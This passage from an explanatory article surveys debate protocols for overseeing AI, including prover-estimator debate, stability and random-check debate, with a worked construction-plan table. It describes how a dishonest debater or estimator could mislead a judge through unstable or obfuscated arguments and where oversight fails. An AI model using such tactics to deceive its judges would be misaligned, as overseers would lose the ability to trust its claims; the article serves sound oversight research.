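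A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against a true claim. If all ten smaller claims are true, the estimator can still say that one is false without saying which. It is then completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points out on each smaller one, so the prover can win only a small bet. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. An argument is stable with a number *ρ* if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the main claim has a probability of at most *ρε* of being wrong, however the errors coincide. When the main claim requires all ten smaller claims to hold, *ρ* is 10.

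Their example of a stable argument is that most studies of a drug show that it works. Suppose two thirds do. The conclusion changes only if a quarter of those favourable studies turn out to be flawed, because that would leave only half of all the studies in favour. A 5% doubt about each favourable study can therefore produce at most a 20% doubt about the conclusion, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are.

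The stakes rise by a factor of *ρ* each round. A dishonest estimator must eventually either start telling the truth, which contradicts its earlier estimates, or be judged by a human. Because the stakes are higher in that round, the honest prover wins back more than it lost before.

Without stability, the protocol still stops false arguments from winning on average, but it also rejects some true ones, because it cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety. If the prover is defending the plan, rejecting a true argument means the builders must rework a sound plan. If the prover is the objector, a true objection fails and a bad plan may go ahead. Developers should therefore think carefully about which side has to provide the stable argument.

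The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the result on any particular plan may still be wrong. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each step. This factor is 4,096 for four claims and about 550 billion for thirteen, which is a good reason to group the cost estimates. Three of the authors found a mistake in the earlier version's main theorem and fixed it by changing the definition of stability.

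### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bets with random checks. One debater splits its claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks one of the smaller claims at random, using a formula that makes more important claims more likely to be picked.

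One of their examples is a claim that most papers on a topic support some assumption. If a debater says two thirds do when most do not, at least a quarter of the papers it listed as supporting must be misreported. Each random check therefore has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie, and eleven independent checks expose it about 96% of the time. But if the debater claims 50 papers out of 99, one misreported paper can change the majority, and the opponent would have to check all 50. Under the protocol, such a claim counts as unreasonably sensitive.

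The measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, is the same as *ρ*. When every supporting claim counts equally, it is the number of supporting claims divided by the number that must fail to overturn the conclusion. The table applies this measure to the construction plan. For the budget, the table uses the earlier result that an ideal judge who starts at 10% needs six independent hints to pass 50% and thirteen to pass 95%.

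| Conclusion | Supporting claims | Failures needed to overturn it | *ρ* | Chance that one random check exposes a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 256 tasks have no owner | 341 | 86 | 4.0 | 25% |
| At least 341 tasks have no owner | 341 | 1 | 341 | 0.3% |
| The steel cannot go up | 4 | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| The budget is more likely too low than not | 13 | 8 | 1.6 | 62% |
| The budget is at least 95% likely to be too low | 13 | 1 | 13 | 8% |

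The list of 341 tasks is easy to check if the objector uses it to show that a quarter of the tasks have no owner, but very hard if the objector insists on the exact total. The crane example works well because it involves only four facts. A relational flaw spread over a hundred passages would have a *ρ* of 100.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each individual question. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training simpler. The opponent needs to understand only how the argument fits together, and doesn't have to know which claim is false or even estimate how likely each one is.

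However, deeper arguments require more runs. If each claim splits again at *d* levels, a single run catches a false conclusion with a probability of at least 1/*ρᵈ*. With a *ρ* of 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, with access to verdicts but not to the reasoning behind them. All earlier theoretical work on debate treats judgement this way.

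Robustness can even make a second debater unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. They show that a single untrusted model is enough if the conclusion would survive a small share of wrong answers, because the judge can then spot-check a few answers. If the conclusion depends on every answer, the judge may have to check them all. They think robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers, since people make mistakes anyway, and suggest achieving it by rephrasing questions or taking the majority view of several people.

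### Uncertain weights

The table makes the thirteen cost estimates look easier to judge than they are, because it treats each hint as either genuine or not. In a real debate, the objector also has to claim that each hint is worth a factor of about 1.5. If the true factor is 1.45, an ideal judge should end at 93% instead of just over 95%. No judge could reliably tell 1.45 from 1.5 by looking at a scaffolding estimate, so the judge can't settle whether the objector has reached 95%. The weaker conclusion, that the budget is more likely too low than not, is much safer because it holds unless the average factor falls below about 1.18.

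Stability also doesn't help when people are too unsure of the individual claims. With a *ρ* of 13, an 8% chance of error in each claim is enough to raise the bound on the conclusion's chance of error to 100%, which guarantees nothing. An objector who has many weak hints and needs nearly all of them will usually be in this position.

Overlap between the hints makes this worse. To defend the 95% conclusion, the objector needs all thirteen hints to be genuine and all 78 pairs of them to be independent, since one fully redundant pair would leave only twelve hints' worth of evidence. That makes 91 claims that must all hold, and a *ρ* of 91. The objector could replace the 78 claims with one, "these estimates are independent of one another", but the judge would then have to decide in a single step the question that Barnes considered so difficult. Claiming less is the better solution, and an objector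 who can find twenty or thirty independent hints can still make the case if several of them fail.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest it may be possible to separate exact claims from noisy ones. Debaters would prove the exact claims in a form a computer can check and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. In the construction plan, a program could compare the crane's dates with the steel's, while the debaters argue about the budget. This approach works only if the noisy claims have stable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not know how often they do.

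### Readings with no steps

All these protocols need an argument that the debater can divide into steps. Barnes's team often could not give such an argument for their readings of a story. For example, a reader might sense that a novel's narrator is lying from the way the narrator's sentences become stiff whenever a certain character appears.

The reader could still produce a tree of claims afterwards. One branch might be that "naturally" on page 12 is a little cold, and another that the narrator avoids the character's first name. But Barnes and Christiano point out that even an honest debater may have to give an argument structured differently from the reasoning that led to the belief. If the opponent shows that the narrator avoids everybody's first name, the reader loses a branch without learning whether the reading is wrong, and the judge learns little about it too.

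Prover-estimator debate makes this requirement explicit. Its guarantee for honest provers applies only if the prover can correctly answer every smaller claim it makes. A reader who is right about the narrator but guesses at how much each phrase contributes does not meet that condition, and neither does the site manager who feels the schedule is too tight.

### What real models would have to show

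*Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open whether debates between real language models would need as few queries as the theory predicts, and which of the protocols would work in practice. It also leaves open how much more the judge would have to read if the debaters had limited computing power.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that experiments with prover-estimator debate give the two models different jobs, with one proposing and defending a solution while the other looks for flaws and states probabilities. They also suggest updating the second model several times for each update to the first, so that the first always trains against an opponent that has adapted to its current arguments.

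The running count would be easy to test first. An experimenter could write a plan with a known number of tasks that have no owner, have one model inflate the count, and see how often the other model finds a false line. To test for obfuscated arguments, the experimenter would need a plan with a known flaw that neither model can find.
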